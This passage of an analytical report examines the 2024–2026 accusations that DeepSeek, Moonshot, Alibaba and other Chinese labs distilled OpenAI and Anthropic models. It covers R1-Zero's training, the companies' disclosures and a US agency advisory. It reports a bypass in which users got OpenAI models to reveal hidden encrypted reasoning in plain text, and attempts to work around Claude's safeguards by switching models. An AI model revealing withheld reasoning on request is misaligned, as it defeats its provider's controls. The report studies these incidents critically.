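The most specific claim about this period is that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API. The claim appears in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions. Outsiders have not seen the logs. Even if Microsoft identified the people correctly, the logs could show only that they collected answers, not what they did with them. DeepSeek certainly had some access to OpenAI's models, because its own researchers report using GPT-4 Turbo to judge R1's answers on two benchmarks.

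Later accounts have tended to state the claim more strongly. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. Nolan's article from the time instead describes an investigation, a general complaint from OpenAI and a remark by Sacks.

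### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek addressed the charge in an appendix to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. R1 started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek says it pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add any such text during the last phase of pretraining, when developers usually switch to their best data.

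DeepSeek denies deliberately including answers from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's training data, while admitting that the data contained some. The model learned from those answers in the same way whether or not DeepSeek had put them there. But every company that collects web pages picks up the same text, so it gave DeepSeek no advantage over Meta or Alibaba.

The base model's training data ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. The web pages in the data could therefore include answers by GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but not by o1. GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems.

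The appendix passage also covers only pretraining. V3, the finished chatbot that DeepSeek made from V3-Base, went through supervised fine-tuning on a separate set of answers, part of which DeepSeek reused for R1. If someone at DeepSeek did train on answers bought from OpenAI, that set is a likely place for them.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

The strongest evidence in DeepSeek's favour is R1-Zero, an experimental model that the researchers trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions from people or other models. They used a short template that required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but did not specify what kind of reasoning to use.

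In each training step, the model got 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored mathematics answers by comparing the final result with the known one, and programming answers by running the code against test cases. A second score of equal weight rewarded the correct use of the markers. The researchers did not use another neural network as the grader, because in long training runs a model tends to find bad answers that such a grader scores highly.

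The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Limits are placed on how much one update can change the model. Suppose all 16 answers use the markers properly, so only correctness varies. If 4 are right, each of those has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If none is right, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

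DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, which implies about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning got steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both the length and the score jumped.

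Memorization is an unlikely explanation. AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's cut-off date, so its problems could have entered the training data if DeepSeek's filter missed them, and DeepSeek's researchers concede that the filter misses paraphrases. But they also tested R1-Zero on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the cut-off. R1-Zero scored 88.1%, compared with 67.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 10.8% for GPT-4o.

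R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to follow, and the model was poor at anything without a checkable answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero as a teacher. R1-Zero solved several thousand problems, V3 rewrote the correct solutions in a readable style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned on these solutions, ran a round of RL, fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples it also used for its smaller distilled models, and then ran more RL.

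| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining | 15.6 | – | – |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus RL | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, first stage | V3-Base fine-tuned on several thousand traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, second stage | RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, third stage | V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
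| R1 | RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |
| OpenAI's o1 | – | 79.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 84.3 | 51.1 |

In the first stage of R1's training, a few thousand traces from a good reasoning model raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Stolen o1 traces might in principle have done the same, but OpenAI hid those traces from its customers. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step answers o1 did show could have been enough to train a rival. They might well have helped, but R1-Zero, which was trained without any examples, scored higher on AIME than R1 did after its first stage.

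### What R1-Zero leaves open

If DeepSeek described the run truthfully, it did not need o1's reasoning to match o1's results in mathematics. Its description is believable because the DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B and K2 Think teams both got large improvements from RL on a Qwen base model without first training it on reasoning traces.

The charge is harder to rule out for the base model, V3-Base. RL can only reinforce solutions that a model already finds some of the time. A model that solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts has a 93% chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 tries. At 1%, the chance is only 15%, and most of the computing goes into groups of answers with no correct one to reinforce. If text by OpenAI's models helped raise V3-Base's success rate from the lower figure to the higher one, it contributed to R1-Zero's success even though nobody copied a reasoning trace. DeepSeek's researchers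 say that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning and that this is why RL had plausible attempts to work with. They do not say how much of that reasoning came from other models.

DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that predates o1. The model improved, so o1's text was not necessary for the improvement. This is weak evidence against the charge of copying OpenAI, because Alibaba's model may also have been trained on GPT-4's answers. A strong base model with no machine-written text in its training data would now be hard to find.

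R1-Zero also doesn't show whether the rest of R1 was copied from OpenAI. In the table, R1 scores only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but its score for following instructions nearly doubles and its score on general requests more than triples. DeepSeek reused V3's fine-tuning data for these last two skills, which were also what Alpaca and Vicuna had picked up most easily from OpenAI's models. A developer could have copied OpenAI for these skills and still have trained R1-Zero exactly as described. That copying would have saved some work on tone and format, but it would not explain why R1 alarmed people in Washington.

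### What DeepSeek had built itself

*DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and more than 170 others, and marks only five people as having left the team. In the core group, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in 2024, and wrote the first version. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding correct results was enough to produce long reasoning. Others in the group handled the mathematics data, the programming data and the labelling. Six engineers built the RL software, and three people monitored the final run.

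That software has four parts, which generate answers, score them with reward models, check them against rules and update the model's parameters. Running test cases on the model's code is slow, so the system does it while generating the next answers. Each part moves its models out of the processors' memory when it finishes, to make room for the next. DeepSeek generates the text with vLLM, an open-source program it adapted to run a model with 671 billion parameters across many machines. A company cannot get this kind of engineering by collecting a chatbot's replies.

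The R1 runs used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors. The researchers had first tested the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100s. These processors were for one project and don't indicate DeepSeek's total stock. Just Security reports that in February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which American export rules bar from China. If that is true, DeepSeek got around its shortage of processors in a way unrelated to copying another model's answers.

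The published costs are lower than for almost any comparable project, mainly because they cover so little.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base, the trial runs on the smaller model, any failed runs, and everyone's salary. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token gives

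$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

At the processor speed and efficiency assumed earlier for K2-V2, that is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or $4.6 million at the same price, about 16 times the cost of everything in the table. Just Security puts R1's reported training cost at roughly $6 million, which is about what one successful pretraining run and the R1 runs would cost at rental prices. That leaves very little for research and nothing for buying a cluster.

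We can also use the table to estimate what DeepSeek could have saved by copying. With good traces from o1, it would not have needed to train R1-Zero as a teacher or generate data from it. That would have saved about $212,000 in computing, less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of the base model. The staff time spent working out how to train R1-Zero was probably worth much more. A laboratory in a hurry might have been glad to skip that step, but DeepSeek did not skip it.

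DeepSeek was therefore already a strong organization when it was first accused. It had pretrained a large base model, invented its own RL method, written the software to run it and kept its staff together. The newsletter post *DeepSeek Don't Panic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of Chinese AI development, argued in January 2025 that V3 and R1 were roughly what existing trends in cost and capability would have predicted. If DeepSeek did copy OpenAI, it did so to save time on work it could have done itself.

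R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but trailed it in practical code editing and factual knowledge. It scored 53.3% against o1's 61.7% on Aider, a code-editing test, and 30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025 in the ranking that corrects for style. The gap in factual knowledge is what one would expect if DeepSeek had a weaker base model and a very good RL method. If DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's answers on an enormous scale, one might expect R1 to know more.

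### The memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass on requests and hide their origin. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorized resellers were helping customers get round its controls. OpenAI believed DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor.

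This account goes further than the 2025 statements because it names the company and describes what its employees did. FDD calls it new evidence, but it consists entirely of OpenAI's own descriptions of an internal review. The published reports include no count of requests, no dates, no explanation of how OpenAI linked the accounts to DeepSeek, and no reply from DeepSeek. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* puts DeepSeek's use of Claude at more than 150,000 exchanges.

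Some of the conduct is also normal for API customers, who often write code to collect a model's outputs. The routers are stronger evidence, since they suggest that somebody had a reason to hide. But OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so engineers there who only want to use the models or compare them with their own also have to disguise their location. DeepSeek said it took o1's scores from OpenAI's published figures because the API was difficult to reach from mainland China.

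OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the accusation. Bloomberg points out that DeepSeek and many other Chinese models are available without a monthly subscription, so widespread distillation could threaten American companies that have invested billions in infrastructure and charge for their best services. The accusation may still be true, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to want evidence beyond its own statements.

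American intelligence and security agencies have since supported the charge. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies. The agencies said the six had together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, in campaigns going back to at least late 2024, which would be before R1's release. The agencies are also unlikely to have named all six companies and all four model families by mistake.

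DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so "billions of tokens" is enough for one or more good fine-tuning sets. But even ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text used to pretrain V3-Base, so the companies would still have had to build or borrow a base model.

### The charge against Moonshot

OpenAI next accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had completely stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

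The users wanted reasoning traces, which OpenAI sends to customers only in encrypted form. They got the models to reproduce the hidden reasoning in plain text, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the fault. This part of the story is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing weakness in its own product, and outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August. It also supports Lambert's suspicion that serious copiers were obtaining hidden traces.

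The link to Moonshot is much weaker. OpenAI said people working on Moonshot's behalf were responsible for a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it was unclear whether the rest was connected. It published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson it would not share more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and within days the White House accused it of large-scale distillation from American models. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied in an interview that K3 was a copy of existing models and attributed its performance to new architecture, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). In the same report, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance,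 but attacked Moonshot for giving the model away. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that week that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) complained that nobody had produced evidence.

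The July campaign is very unlikely to have contributed much to K3, given OpenAI's own dates. The activity began 15 days before K3's release and became heavy only a week after the release. Data collected at the peak could only have gone into a later model. Moonshot might have copied OpenAI before July, but OpenAI's account of the campaign does not support that claim.

The number of prompts is also modest. If each of the 16,000 from those two days produced one usable trace, they would amount to 2% of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. That many could still be useful, since s1 produced a respectable reasoning model from 1,000. But they would be most useful to a developer with a strong base model and no reasoning data, and Moonshot was not in that position in the summer of 2026.

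CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that copied responses let Chinese developers improve faster than they would alone, and spare their scarce processors because American machines generate the data. Other Chinese developers can then learn from the first one's model. This is a better argument than the claim that Chinese laboratories simply steal American models. Just Security supports sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. It expects the gain to depend partly on how well a laboratory can work the data into its own training, which means a strong laboratory would gain more from stolen traces than a weak one.

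### American developers and OpenAI's outputs

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over K3 but also described distillation as common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second claim is somewhat at odds with the first, but it is correct. Stanford's Alpaca, Vicuna and Microsoft's Orca were all trained on OpenAI's outputs, and their developers disclosed this.

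The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Their complaint is about false accounts, disguised traffic and the evasion of controls. Just Security discusses another objection, that American companies trained their own models on material from the internet, often without asking permission. Whether or not the complaint is fair, finding OpenAI's text in DeepSeek's training data would not by itself show that DeepSeek was less able to train models without it. Microsoft could train models without OpenAI's answers, but used 6 million of them for Orca because they were convenient.

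## The campaigns against Claude reported in 2026

Three times in 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of copying Claude, and unlike OpenAI it gave numbers for most of the companies it named. In February it counted 16 million exchanges by three companies. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. The same month, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

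If the numbers are right, several companies collected far more text than the academic projects of 2023 and 2025 trained on. It is much less clear how far this improved their models. Anthropic says its own research found a significant gain from copying, but it has not published the experiments.

### Sixteen million exchanges in February

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

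DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning on a range of tasks, grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and answer politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic (many-step) work with tools. MiniMax's exchanges, more than 13 million in total, were aimed at agentic coding and tool use.

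Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is more specific than any that OpenAI published for its charge against DeepSeek, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

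In Interconnects, Lambert estimates the volume of data by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Sixteen million exchanges would then contain 160 to 400 billion tokens, 8 to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT data. Lambert thinks this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek had already generated with R1 for its own fine-tuning. He expects that this share had a negligible effect.

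### Alibaba and the larger counts

Anthropic made its second accusation in a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. The company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

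Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, gives the fullest account. It names seven developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic gives counts for the first five. These cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the table also shows daily averages. The token figures are estimates based on Lambert's assumption.

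| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 | – | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | not given | 3.4 million | – | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million | – | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 | 288–720 billion |
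| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 230–575 billion |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 121–303 billion |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 4–10 billion |

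DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. In two weeks, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February. This daily rate may not apply to the rest of the summer, because Anthropic may have picked an unusually busy two weeks.

The two counts for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within those weeks, the later count includes another 122 million. That is about 2.2 million a day over the remaining 56 days to the end of July. Either the campaign more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day.

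Alibaba mainly wanted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering, long agentic tasks and kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the traces into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also collected reasoning from Opus models. Xiaomi took conversations between its own MiMo models and their users, put them through Claude, and used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

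Anthropic again claims high confidence in these attributions, but it explains them less fully than it did in February. Some details suggest it had better evidence than network addresses. It describes SenseTime using Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and reports why Zhipu's employees switched from one model to another. A company that does its engineering with Claude sends Anthropic its code and instructions, which probably name the models under development.

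### How much text an exchange contains

Agentic work makes the token estimates unreliable. When a model works through a task in steps, the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and each adds 500 tokens. The last exchange contains 25,000 tokens and the average one 12,750, well within Lambert's range. The 50 exchanges together contain 637,500 tokens, but only 25,000 are distinct.

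If all of Alibaba's traffic looked like this, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks and 75 billion tokens of distinct text, still almost four times the size of Olmo 3's SFT set. February's 16 million would come to 8 billion tokens, less than half the size of that set. The real traffic was surely a mixture, and Anthropic has not said how long the exchanges were or how many belonged to the same task. So the February total could be anything from a fairly ordinary fine-tuning set to one many times larger than Olmo's.

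Many exchanges also produced no new training examples. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data and write tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as those of their own models. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, or about an eighth of its average daily traffic with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

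If this is true, some customers' good opinion of the Chinese models was based on Claude's answers. Outside tests run through the companies' own services could also have measured Claude, especially for DeepSeek, which Anthropic says chose requests from coding tools. Tests by people who ran the published models on their own machines would not be affected.

The counts leave out some copying. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could acquire training data without sending Claude a request. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax set up a company to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models so that it could collect the exchanges that passed through it. Anthropic gives no number of exchanges for either case. It can count only the traffic that it detected and attributed, and attribution is harder because resellers mix requests from laboratories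 with those of unrelated customers.

### Anthropic's unpublished experiments

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It does not disclose the student models, the number of examples, the tests or the scores, so readers cannot tell how much the students improved or how close they came to Claude.

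A model trained on a million of Claude's answers would almost certainly beat the same model without them. But a developer can also train on answers from open-weight models, which produced large gains for Olmo 3 and K2-V2. To measure how much access to Claude adds, an experimenter would therefore have to train two copies of the same base model, one on Claude's answers and the other on an equal number from a good open-weight model, and compare the results. Anthropic may have done this, but it has not said so.

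*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports scores, averaged over three runs, for a much smaller case. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Meta model, on traces from three commercial models and, for comparison, on questions with bare answers.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
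| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces helped a lot with school mathematics. Much of that gain probably came from getting the model to write out its working at all, since training on bare answers teaches it to guess the result immediately. On the harder problems, training on the traces scored between one and five points higher than training on the answers alone. The three teachers gave fairly similar results, so a copier shut out of one service would have lost little by using another. These findings may not apply to Alibaba or Moonshot, which train far larger models and wanted Claude's help with long programming tasks, where there may be more to learn and fewer good models to learn it from.

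### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic's main argument for treating the campaigns as a security problem is that copied models lack the original's safeguards. In February Anthropic wrote that such models were "unlikely to retain" those safeguards, and warned that governments could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. By September it stated without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer.

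Anthropic uses systems outside the model to screen requests and ban accounts, and a developer can't copy those systems from Claude's answers. Claude's own refusals are text, so a student model can learn them, as the Berkeley imitation models of 2023 learned ChatGPT's. But a dataset of programming tasks will contain few refusals, and a developer can easily delete them.

Anthropic is probably right about the campaigns it describes. But the result depends heavily on what the student's developer does next, because a company can add safeguards or leave them out whether or not it copies Claude's coding. Neither disclosure includes a test of how the accused companies' models respond to dangerous requests.

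Safeguards on the teacher model can also limit what a copier obtains. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity work from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company.

Anthropic also claims, again without giving numbers, that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber weapons even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible because a model that reasons better can make better use of what it knows. But if the exchanges contained little biology, most of the student's biological knowledge must have come from its own pretraining. Training the student on an open-weight model's reasoning might then have carried much the same risk.

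### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued their joint advisory on distillation. They wrote that copying American models forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Their list adds StepFun to the companies Anthropic had named and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime.

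SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' accusations against each company. The agencies say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at customer service and agentic work, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Step 4 at coding and agentic work. They also say Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. The Z.ai claim is consistent with Anthropic's count of exchanges for Zhipu, as the company is also known. That count implies tens of billions of tokens at the exchange lengths Lambert uses, and fewer if the exchanges were shorter.

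Two of the charges fit less well with other evidence. The agencies say DeepSeek used copied data to train V3 and R1, and they list the models it copied from. But the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models came out later. Of the models SecureWorld lists, only the versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, although the newer ones could have helped with the updates DeepSeek released during 2025. The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, though the figure leaves out research and salaries too.

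The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Two days after the agencies made the claim, Anthropic wrote that only one of the distillation cases in its own report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The report describes an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable, and its section on Moonshot does not mention Fable. Anthropic included only selected cases, so the agencies may know of something it left out.

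The advisory is also not entirely independent of Anthropic. It repeats the detail about MiniMax changing its target within 24 hours and refers to industry disclosures, similar to Anthropic's in February, about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies presumably have their own sources too. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them.

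The counts of answers measure only what the companies took from American services, so even a very large count would not show that copying is the "core" of a company's strategy. Showing that would require knowing how much the company spent on pretraining, RL and research, and how much worse its models would have been without the answers.

### Beijing's reply and the Chinese documents

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on AI development in China.

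China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did provide a detailed list of allegations, which the ministry did not answer one by one.

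Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft. This account comes from an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published on 17 November.

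The investigation is useful because it relies largely on what Chinese organizations wrote themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model to build 10,750 bilingual examples, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the result. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models.

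These projects show that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, sometimes openly, but they do not confirm the covert campaigns, which were thousands of times larger. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. According to AsiaOne, an American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

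### The organization behind a campaign

Running one of these campaigns takes a capable organization. It has to decide which abilities to target, write varied prompts, keep thousands of accounts working and respond when the provider closes them. One laboratory made more than 12,000 trial requests before it began a larger collection. SecureWorld compares the effort to running a production system, with central software to manage requests and control costs. The staff then have to clean the answers, discard the bad ones and train on the rest to find out which help. Most of Zhipu's requests during its ten days in June were for cleaning.

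The cost is substantial but not prohibitive. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, which is low for a model like Opus, Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $3.8 million, about what the Olmo 3 team estimated for its whole training run. The actual bill could have been lower, because resellers charge a fraction of the official price and, according to Anthropic, some accounts used stolen cards and credentials.

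The company also needs a model that it can train on the answers. In February Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. Both claims suit Anthropic's long-standing support for restricting sales of those chips to China. Still, the second claim means that Anthropic does not think copying can replace computing power.

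Some of the practices Anthropic found in September could help a weaker developer. SenseTime's purchases show that a company can buy ready-made transcripts instead of running a campaign. These companies also used Claude for more than answers to imitate. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to build internal software, create RL environments and work on model architecture. This work directly replaces engineers' time, so a company short of good engineers would gain more from it than Alibaba did. It is also hard to detect because it looks like what other software companies do with Claude.

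Copying also leaves a company dependent on continued access to the stronger model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, argued in an April memo that companies relying on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. If Anthropic closes a company's accounts, models already trained on Claude's outputs keep what they learned, but the next model is at risk, especially if the company cannot improve its models in any other way.

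Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have identified such a company. All eight developers they named already had their own models and training staff. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying the most, was supplying base models to much of the world's open research long before the campaign began.

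## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: what copying supplies and what a lab must still build

Moonshot and Zhipu are among the companies that Anthropic and the American agencies accuse of copying. In the summer of 2026 they also had the two strongest open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Both companies have published a good deal about how they train their models, so we can examine each stage for where the outputs of another company's model could have helped.

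A stronger model's answers help most with supervised fine-tuning and very little with pretraining. In the last stage, when a developer merges several of its own specialist models into one, a closed model such as Claude cannot serve as a teacher. Estimates of the overall benefit of copying are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks copying might reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but some Chinese developers have less than a tenth of the computing power of a leading American company.

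### How close the two models came

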